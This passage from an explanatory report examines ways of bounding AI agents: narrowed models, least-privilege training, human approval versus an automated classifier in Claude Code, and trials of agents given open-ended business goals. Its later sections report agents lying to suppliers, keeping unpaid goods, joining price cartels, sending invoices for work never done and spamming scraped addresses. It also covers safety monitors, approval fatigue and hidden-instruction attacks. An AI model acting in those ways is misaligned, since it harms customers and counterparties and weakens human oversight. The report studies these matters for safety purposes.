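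The alternative is to start with a general model and remove what isn't needed. This is difficult because skills don't occupy separate parts of a network. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, perhaps because the network has to represent more features than it has neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of puzzles and then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. The networks could often still recover some skill at the other family. Further training that penalised the use of many neurons separated the two skills better, and the unwanted skill then did not return.

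Michaud and colleagues also cut down the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Cutting down the general model still took less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. However, they did not test what else the smaller model could do, so it may not have been limited to Python.

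Whether developers could narrow a frontier model without weakening it depends partly on what general ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, they should in principle be able to transfer the ones they want. If it comes from a single general method of thinking, Michaud and colleagues expect that equally strong narrow systems would be hard to make.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, limit a model's capacity for each request and leave the full model available for others. Language models process text by multiplying it, in numerical form, by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The researchers rewrote these matrices as sums of simple components in a fixed order:

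W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. The operator chooses g, the number of components the model may use. The researchers retrained the models at full capacity and at randomly reduced capacity, since simply cutting components from an ordinary model ruined it. They then tested three small models on artificial tasks. The table gives accuracy at full capacity and with one sixteenth of the components:

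| Model | Are the brackets balanced? | Is one string longer? | Does the string contain a pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% → 92% | 99% → 71% | 100% → 78% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 99% → 87% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 76% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 100% → 98% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 97% |

Short, simple strings remained easy at low capacity, and most of the losses came from long or deeply nested ones. A system can therefore start with the fewest components and add more whenever the model's confidence is low. For Qwen2.5 on the pattern task, this gave 90% accuracy with a fifth of the components on average, so it lost about ten points of accuracy and needed extra computing time for repeated attempts.

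Lower capacity also differs from an instruction to refuse. Rauba and colleagues told Pythia to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. A simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity at high capacity but not at the lowest capacities, so at those levels the model was no longer computing the answer. In Qwen2.5, they searched many combinations of reductions and found some that lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. They warn that further training or clever prompts might restore the suppressed abilities.

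The results in the table vary so much between models that extrapolating to frontier systems is risky. Pythia and Llama 3.2 have about the same number of parameters, yet Pythia lost 24 points on the pattern task and Llama lost 3. The finding most likely to carry over is that performance drops first on hard requests. If it does carry over, average scores would understate the loss for anyone who uses a frontier model mainly for the hardest tasks.

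### Specialists against generalists

Specialised models have done better than general ones in some recent comparisons and worse in others. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on interpreting laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, compared with 29.0% for the best specialist.

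In contrast, *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a general model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, outperformed frontier models at sorting documents into fixed categories after further training on that task. Its lead was 15 to 20 points, and 7.4 points on real data.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of specialisation, because the models also differ in size and origin. The labels are also relative. Han and colleagues count Intern-S1-Pro among the science specialists, but its developers present it in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) as a generalist that outperforms a specialised biology model. On one protein task it scored 78.1, while the biology model, trained on the same underlying data, scored 2.6. Intern-S1-Pro's larger size may explain much of that gap.

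Comparisons that start from the same general model are more informative, but their results also conflict. In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026), extra training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on two fitness certification exams from 52% to 57% and from 70% to 79%, and its general score by three points. But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medically trained version of Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

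One plausible explanation is that specialised training helps when it supplies something the general model lacks. The security task required sorting documents into 51 subcategories that no general model had learned, and GPT-5 invented names that weren't on the list. Much of the specialised model's advantage came from keeping to the list, and a program that rejected invalid names might reproduce part of that advantage. In *ELBench* (2026), two specialised education models led neither of the education tests, which suggests that a strong general model may already have absorbed most of the public teaching material. *MedMeta* (2026) also fits this explanation. A medical version of Google's Gemma model wrote better conclusions from memory than the general version, but the difference largely disappeared when both were given the source studies.

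Specialisation can also make a model much worse outside the trained task. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), retraining all of a Qwen3 model's parameters on chemistry questions greatly improved its results on those questions but severely worsened its results on other tasks.

Nearly all of these specialists began as general models, so they don't show how a language model trained on one field alone would compare. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such a model, trained only on a type of engineering calculation for shafts. Its developers did not compare it with a general model trained further on the same examples, and they call the question open.

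### Training for restraint

A model can also keep all its abilities and learn to use less access than it has. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Alexander Tu and Michael Tu trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to do this. A program scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. Each task had a sufficient level for each kind, and the program measured how far the agent went beyond it:

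excess = max(highest level used − sufficient level, 0)

The agent earned the most reward for completing the task, so it could not do well by refusing everything. It lost reward for excess authority, and the most heavily weighted penalty was for attempting actions that the environment had to block.

The researchers trained the model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64% to 98%, while the share that succeeded with it fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, so overall success rose from 69% to 99%. Capability rose rather than fell, but practice on similar tasks may explain some or all of the gain. Isolating the effect of restraint would require a comparison with a model that had the same practice but no penalty for excess authority. The result also comes from the best of three training runs, which reached 98% on a smaller set of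 tasks, while the other two reached about 86%.

The restraint did not transfer by itself to ToolPrivBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark. It gives agents a standard tool and a more powerful one, either of which is enough for the task, and tests whether they choose the more powerful one, for instance after the standard tool briefly fails. The original model chose the more powerful tool in 45.2% of 544 scenarios, and the trained model did in 45.0%.

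The researchers then continued training on 400 tasks, half from the earlier set and half new ones in the style of ToolPrivBench. Unnecessary use of the powerful tool fell from 45.04% to 38.05%. The model kept its earlier abilities. It completed 98.8% of the 500 tasks without excess authority, up from 98.5%, and scored 83.5% on a general test of choosing tools, down from 83.6%. It also completed 533 of the ToolPrivBench scenarios, up from 514, so the drop in unnecessary use did not come from completing fewer tasks.

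The improvement on ToolPrivBench came only after practice on similar tasks, so developers of frontier agents probably can't rely on restraint learned in one setting to appear in another. Larger models trained on more varied work may generalise better, but a study of one small model and mostly synthetic tasks can't show whether they do. After the continued training, an explicit instruction to use minimal access reduced unnecessary use of the powerful tool to 26.7%, or 145 scenarios. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission gates and sandboxes around even a trained model.

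## What human approval of each step costs and what it prevents

A permission gate can only apply rules that somebody has written. For actions that no rule covers, a developer can have the harness stop and ask a person. The coding agent Claude Code long worked this way. It asked for approval by default before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

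The model proposes an action, such as a command that runs a project's tests. The harness shows the user the command, and the agent does nothing until the user answers. The user can allow the command once, tell the harness to stop asking about such commands, or refuse. If the user agrees, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which proposes its next action.

Answering an approval prompt takes little time. In an experiment described below, people spent about eight seconds on each prompt, so 100 prompts would take them 13 minutes. But if the user is doing something else and takes two minutes to notice each prompt, the same 100 prompts hold the agent up for about three and a half hours. The user can avoid this delay by watching the screen, but then can't do other work. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained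 that constant clicking cancelled out the speed the agent was supposed to bring.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many similar prompts stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse.

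The prompts are also hard to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) puts the difficulty in general terms: the paper observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

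More approval prompts can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result by modeling a reviewer who tires. In the model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. The paper did not study real reviewers, but Anthropic has since measured the decline in real reviewers' performance.

### Replacing the prompts with an automated check

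Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test so far of removing step-by-step approval. In auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those in its project. A separate classifier model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

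On Team and Enterprise plans, users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project) than other users. If auto mode caused all of this difference, approvals had reduced the other users' output by a fifth. But people chose whether to adopt auto mode, and those who did may have been heavier users with more work suited to agents. The comparison could also understate the effect of approvals, since some of the other users had presumably already switched off most prompts. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

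Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, so they evidently do read some requests.

In a controlled test of attention, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

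The classifier missed only six of the commands that people caught. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The test probably understates how well people judge commands in their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. It also measured the kind of judgement at which users have the least advantage. Anybody with the right knowledge can recognise a plainly dangerous command, but only the user knows whether "clean up my branches" included the copies on a shared server. The classifier does worse when the answer depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded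 that the user had agreed. No comparable figure exists for users judging those 52 actions.

The automated check causes little delay. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, or about two in every 500. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt by another route.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because a model graded the harm and users chose their own modes. A commissioned test used malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but this adds very little evidence because only 0.09% succeeded with no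 check.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran or commissioned all of these tests and had a commercial reason to prefer longer uninterrupted runs. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for ordinary design bias alone to explain, but the company chose which commands to plant and which comparisons to publish.

Many users had already loosened their settings, so auto mode meant more checking for them than before. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. These rules were mostly broad, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% had at some time bypassed permissions or set the program to stop prompting for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

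On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users could still choose another setting. On 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on).

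### An independent comparison

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval without a vendor's involvement. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

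| | Approve every action | Automated check first | User's own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | high, no reliable difference |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent by the person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action blocked well over half of the excessive ones, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but under much easier conditions. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't asked for, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Participants also welcomed some of the "excessive" actions. Most, for example, agreed to let the assistant call the airport about their flight.

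The automated check removed eight harmless prompts and passed all seven excessive actions to the user. If fatigue had mattered, users should have judged those seven better with fewer prompts, but they judged them slightly worse. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The first column also shows a small loss of capability, since users who were asked to approve every action refused about 6% of the steps their own tasks required.

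Of the three designs, letting people write rules beforehand protected them least. They could allow, forbid or ask to be consulted about each of four kinds of action, and they chose to be consulted 81% of the time. When consulted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Yan can't say exactly why, because the designs differ in several ways.

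### The same agent with and without a person running its steps

The costs of approval look different when the work itself is slow. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, built an agent on Claude Code that measures quantum devices at temperatures near absolute zero. In one mode, the agent writes the code for each measurement and a person runs it. In the other, the agent runs the code itself. Both modes appear in six sessions in which the agent looked for superconductivity (electrical conduction without resistance) in a graphene device:

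| Session | Who ran the measurements | Hours | Interventions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | 22.7 | 10 | None |
| 2 | Person | 6.3 | 1 | Not superconducting, then corrected |
| 3 | Person | 6.6 | 0 | Superconducting |
| 4 | Person | 9.1 | 3 | Superconducting |
| 5 | Agent | 4.6 | 3 | Uncertain; the operator ended it early |
| 6 | Agent | 12.6 | 0 | Superconducting |

The only complete session that the agent ran by itself took longer than three of the four sessions in which a person ran the measurements. The comparison is rough because the researchers revised the agent's instructions along the way and the sessions measured different things, but there is no sign that removing the person saved much time. That makes sense if a measurement takes hours and a person who is present can start it in seconds.

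Another HERA session showed why this provision matters. While working alone on a different device, the agent noticed an electrical leak that was growing unexpectedly, stopped, and asked its operator for a decision. After an overnight wait of 11.4 hours, the operator answered that the leak was acceptable. The measurement took 16.2 hours of active work up to the agent's conclusion, so waiting for one answer lengthened it by about 70%. Stopping was reasonable because a mistake could have ruined the device, but the wait was long because nobody was on duty.

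In session 2, the most useful human contribution was advice rather than an approval. The agent had concluded that the device did not superconduct. The operator pointed out in one message that it had not yet searched the whole accessible range, and the agent then found the superconductor. Gomez and colleagues added this advice to the instructions so that the agent no longer needed a person to supply it, and session 6 succeeded without any intervention.

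### Where people raise performance

Experiments with vague instructions measure the value of such knowledge. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out important details. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with permission to question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions let agents fix up to 74% more bugs than they did with the summary alone. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reached 89% of its full-report performance, while its average number of steps rose from 65 to 75.

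Having to consult the user therefore improved performance here, though the gain is an upper estimate for ordinary work because the researchers had removed the details on purpose, and the simulated user answered instantly and knew which files needed changing. An agent that could choose when to ask would get the same benefit without stopping at every step, but the models tested rarely asked unless instructed to, and most were poor at telling a vague report from a complete one.

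A few well-chosen questions can work about as well as a larger number. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask only about things that affect the result and that a user can answer. Its questions led to a success rate of 36.8%, about the same as GPT-5's, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

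People can also help after the work is done. In *UpBench* (2025), agents attempted 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. An expert freelancer marked each result against a list of criteria and explained what was wrong, and the agent could then retry failed jobs once.

| Model | Jobs completed alone | After one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
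| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

The experiment did not include a second attempt without feedback, so part of the gain may come from trying again. Some of the most striking results are also based on few jobs. For example, Sonnet 4's rise from 64% to 93% in data science reflects four more successes in 14 jobs.

Whether the feedback pays depends on the value of the job. *UpBench* gives the break-even value as

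V* = (cost with review − cost without) ÷ (success rate with review − success rate without)

VentureBeat reports that a round of review took about 20 minutes, which comes to $10 a job at an assumed expert wage of $30 an hour. For Sonnet 4, review then pays for itself on jobs worth more than $10 ÷ 0.114, or about $88. This calculation leaves out the cost of the agent's extra computing and assumes that a failed job does no harm. If failures are costly, review pays for itself on cheaper jobs too.

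Research on joint decisions by people and AI helps explain why people add so much here and so little when approving commands. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and reported differences as g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

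In one of these experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as someone does when approving an agent's action.

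The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from October, finds the same pattern, with a somewhat larger loss compared with the better partner alone (g = −0.35, from 171 comparisons). Therefore, as models improve, human approval will lower the quality of more results, as human choices did in Gwern's example of advanced chess.

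A weaker partner can still help if it makes different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems did better than either alone because their errors tended to cancel out. An approver who sees the agent's proposal before forming an opinion probably judges it less independently.

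### Which approvals are worth the delay

Approving the plan brings the most benefit for the least delay. The user makes one decision, before the agent has done any work that a mistake could waste, and can supply missing facts. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they consider them before deciding, although some may simply have changed their minds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans among the most informative things a program can show a user, and the bare commands in most approval prompts among the least informative. However, plan approval does little to stop a dangerous command that appears only later, and it helps little when nobody can foresee the steps of the work.

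Irreversible or far-reaching actions, such as deleting shared data or making a payment, need their own approval because a review at the end comes too late. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Prompts must stay rare for that attention to last, and an automated check can keep them rare. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the check blocked something in only about 10% of sessions, so asking the user about every block would still leave about 90% of sessions without a prompt.

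Reversible work can wait for a review of the final result, which doesn't interrupt the agent and gives the reviewer something concrete to judge. Earlier checks can be worthwhile on long tasks because errors accumulate. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that people who find a wrong result look through the agent's steps from the beginning, correct the first error and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Their method schedules checks by weighing the time this takes against the time an extra check takes. In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, checks scheduled this way cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The method assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will notice the error, which becomes less likely as the number of checks grows.

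Approval of each reversible step prevents the least harm for the time it takes. In the earlier job with 100 prompts, the user could instead approve only the plan, two irreversible actions and the final result. Even if the user took two minutes to notice each request and ten minutes to read the plan and the result, the agent would wait less than half an hour instead of three and a half hours.

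## Trials in which AI systems were given open-ended goals

Tests built from specified tasks can't measure how much bounded systems lose on work that nobody thought to specify. To find out what such work might be worth, researchers can give an agent a broad goal, such as making money, and let it choose its own subtasks.

### Simulated and real shops

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco. Andon Labs gives the agent $500 and tells it that only its bank balance after one simulated year will count. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes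 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The goal is broad and the agent chooses its steps, but it has only a small set of tools and the work has a fixed end.

The table gives average final balances, with each company's older models first. The newest figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Company | Balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
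| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

The best score has risen by about $800 a month, but some newer models earn less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did best in Zhou and colleagues' navigation test when choosing their own steps through a building, but both earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 reached only $5,422. Doing well in that test evidently doesn't guarantee doing well at running a shop. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. Even so, the top score is only a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

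A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra still leads after fees, but its lead shrinks from about $1,090 to $380, which is well within the margin of error.

Some models earned part of their money dishonestly. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. But Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying.

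The results for the Claude models are harder to interpret. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Opus 5 then proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in a competitive version of the test, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, but its refusal to collude can't explain that drop because it had no competitors to fix prices with. Each new model differs from the last in many ways, so these scores can't show how much restraint reduces earnings.

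In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the store lost money. According to The Decoder, the agent turned down $100 for a product worth $15, sold items below cost, and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

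In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business added machines in New York and London. The newer models probably helped, but Anthropic made many other changes at the same time. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Customers had also grown tired of pressing it for deals.

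One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Quoted prices rose and delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. A fixed procedure within a broad goal therefore seems to have improved performance, as the hand-built workflows did in Kumar and colleagues' benchmarks, although Anthropic did not test its effect separately.

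A second agent, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and shared many blind spots.

People still did a good deal of the work in the second phase. They stocked the shelves, had to approve every purchase, and stopped some bad ideas. The two agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, which US law forbids, and the shopkeeper agent offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The phase therefore tested agents that had a broad goal but needed human approval, so it doesn't show how they would perform alone.

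### Businesses that had to find customers

Agents have done much worse when they had to find their own customers than when they ran a vending machine in an office, which already has a location and people who walk past it. The table shows three trials from 2026, in this order: Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* and *7 AI models ran real businesses*, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

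| Goal | Models | Starting money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow an existing phone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | 5 new users, no new revenue |
| Make as much money as possible | Seven models | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue |
| Start a profitable business | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | 77 hours | 12 sales, and all 15 businesses lost money |

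In the first trial, the agent made several sound changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach users. In the second, Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, and it then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The trial cost about $2,800 in model fees and $360 in other spending.

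The third trial, reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), used much newer models. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and advertising, and each agent chose what to sell. All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better than any of them. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business.

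These trials were very short, and a person who had just started a business and bought advertising would probably also be losing money after three days. In the closest comparison with humans, Fable turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, while people typically manage about 4%. Some of the failures also came from limits set by Andon Labs. It banned unsolicited messages to possible customers, which removed one way of finding them. It also required delivery within 24 hours, and Faisal reports that Astra read this rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including one it could have served in time. On this evidence, a company that keeps its agents to specified tasks gives up little income from businesses they might have started themselves, at least for now.

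Agents have also worked towards loosely stated goals over longer periods in the AI Village, a public project that the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, all of them share a group chat, and a goal usually lasts for weeks. The first four agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in a month. Their next goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people at an event, and 23 people came. Viewers could advise the agents, and a volunteer helped run the event, so neither result measures what the agents could have done alone.

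### Agents that set their own tasks

In all of these trials, a person chose the goal. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let the agent choose the goal too. They gave Qwen3-4B, a very small model, tools for reading and writing files and told it to propose a task for itself at the start of each run. It solved these tasks very well, but they were unambitious. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in the text that such models learn from.

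The agent's only memory between runs was a file of notes. When it didn't record that it had finished a task, it would often set itself the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to write down each task, its actions and the outcome. Advice from a user improved the next choice, but the agent didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared. Nachkov and colleagues suspect the main cause of these problems is training, since developers train models to solve tasks and probably never to propose them. The study is purely descriptive, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about current ones.

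In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed each of 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. They gave the agents no task, but a file described each one as curious and easily bored. The island reset every hour for 30 hours, while each agent kept its notes. The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented ball games and tested the island's physics. One drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours and never climbed a platform.

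The researchers then gave these agents four set goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 copies that had never seen the island:

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | More than half |
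| Tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The advantage came from the notes. Many of the agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this discovery from one agent's notes, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. An agent exploring alone can keep a mistake like this indefinitely because nobody is there to correct it.

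The comparison shows that experience helps, but not that agents should choose their own activities. Testing that would require a third group that spent the same 30 hours practising tasks set by a person. Such a group might miss some useful techniques. Six agents, for example, found that a block flies much higher if they throw it in the middle of a jump. The designers didn't know their simulator allowed this, so they could not have set it as an exercise. When the researchers erased the technique from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point.

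Bounded work can also follow free exploration, as it did here. A company could let agents explore a simulation, where mistakes do no damage, then check their notes and give them specified tasks.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's most famous result of 2026 came from an almost opposite arrangement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

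The goal was tightly bounded. People had chosen the problem decades earlier, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had published an exact statement of what would count as one. A computer could check the finished proof line by line. The agents were largely free in how they reached the goal, because there was no published proof to copy. Some program must have divided the work among so many agents, but it could hardly have told them which mathematical ideas to try.

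Of the five kinds of limit, those on steps, approvals and budget would probably have reduced capability the most here. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. If each agent had needed one approval an hour, and each approval had taken the eight seconds that people spent on a prompt in Yan's experiment, the approvals would have taken about 1,960 hours. That would have occupied 22 people without a break for the whole run, and judging a step in a new proof takes far longer than eight seconds.

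Limits on access would probably have reduced capability much less. A search for a proof needs computing power, a proof checker and perhaps a library of papers, but not a bank account or permission to email strangers.

Limiting the goal does not seem to have reduced capability and may well have helped. A precise goal makes automatic checking possible, so thousands of agents can try doubtful ideas and discard the ones that fail. In business, feedback is slow and easy to misread, and someone might pay a false invoice that an agent sends. This difference in checking may do more than the breadth of the goal to explain why the proof succeeded and the businesses failed. A broad goal with quick, reliable feedback might also work well.

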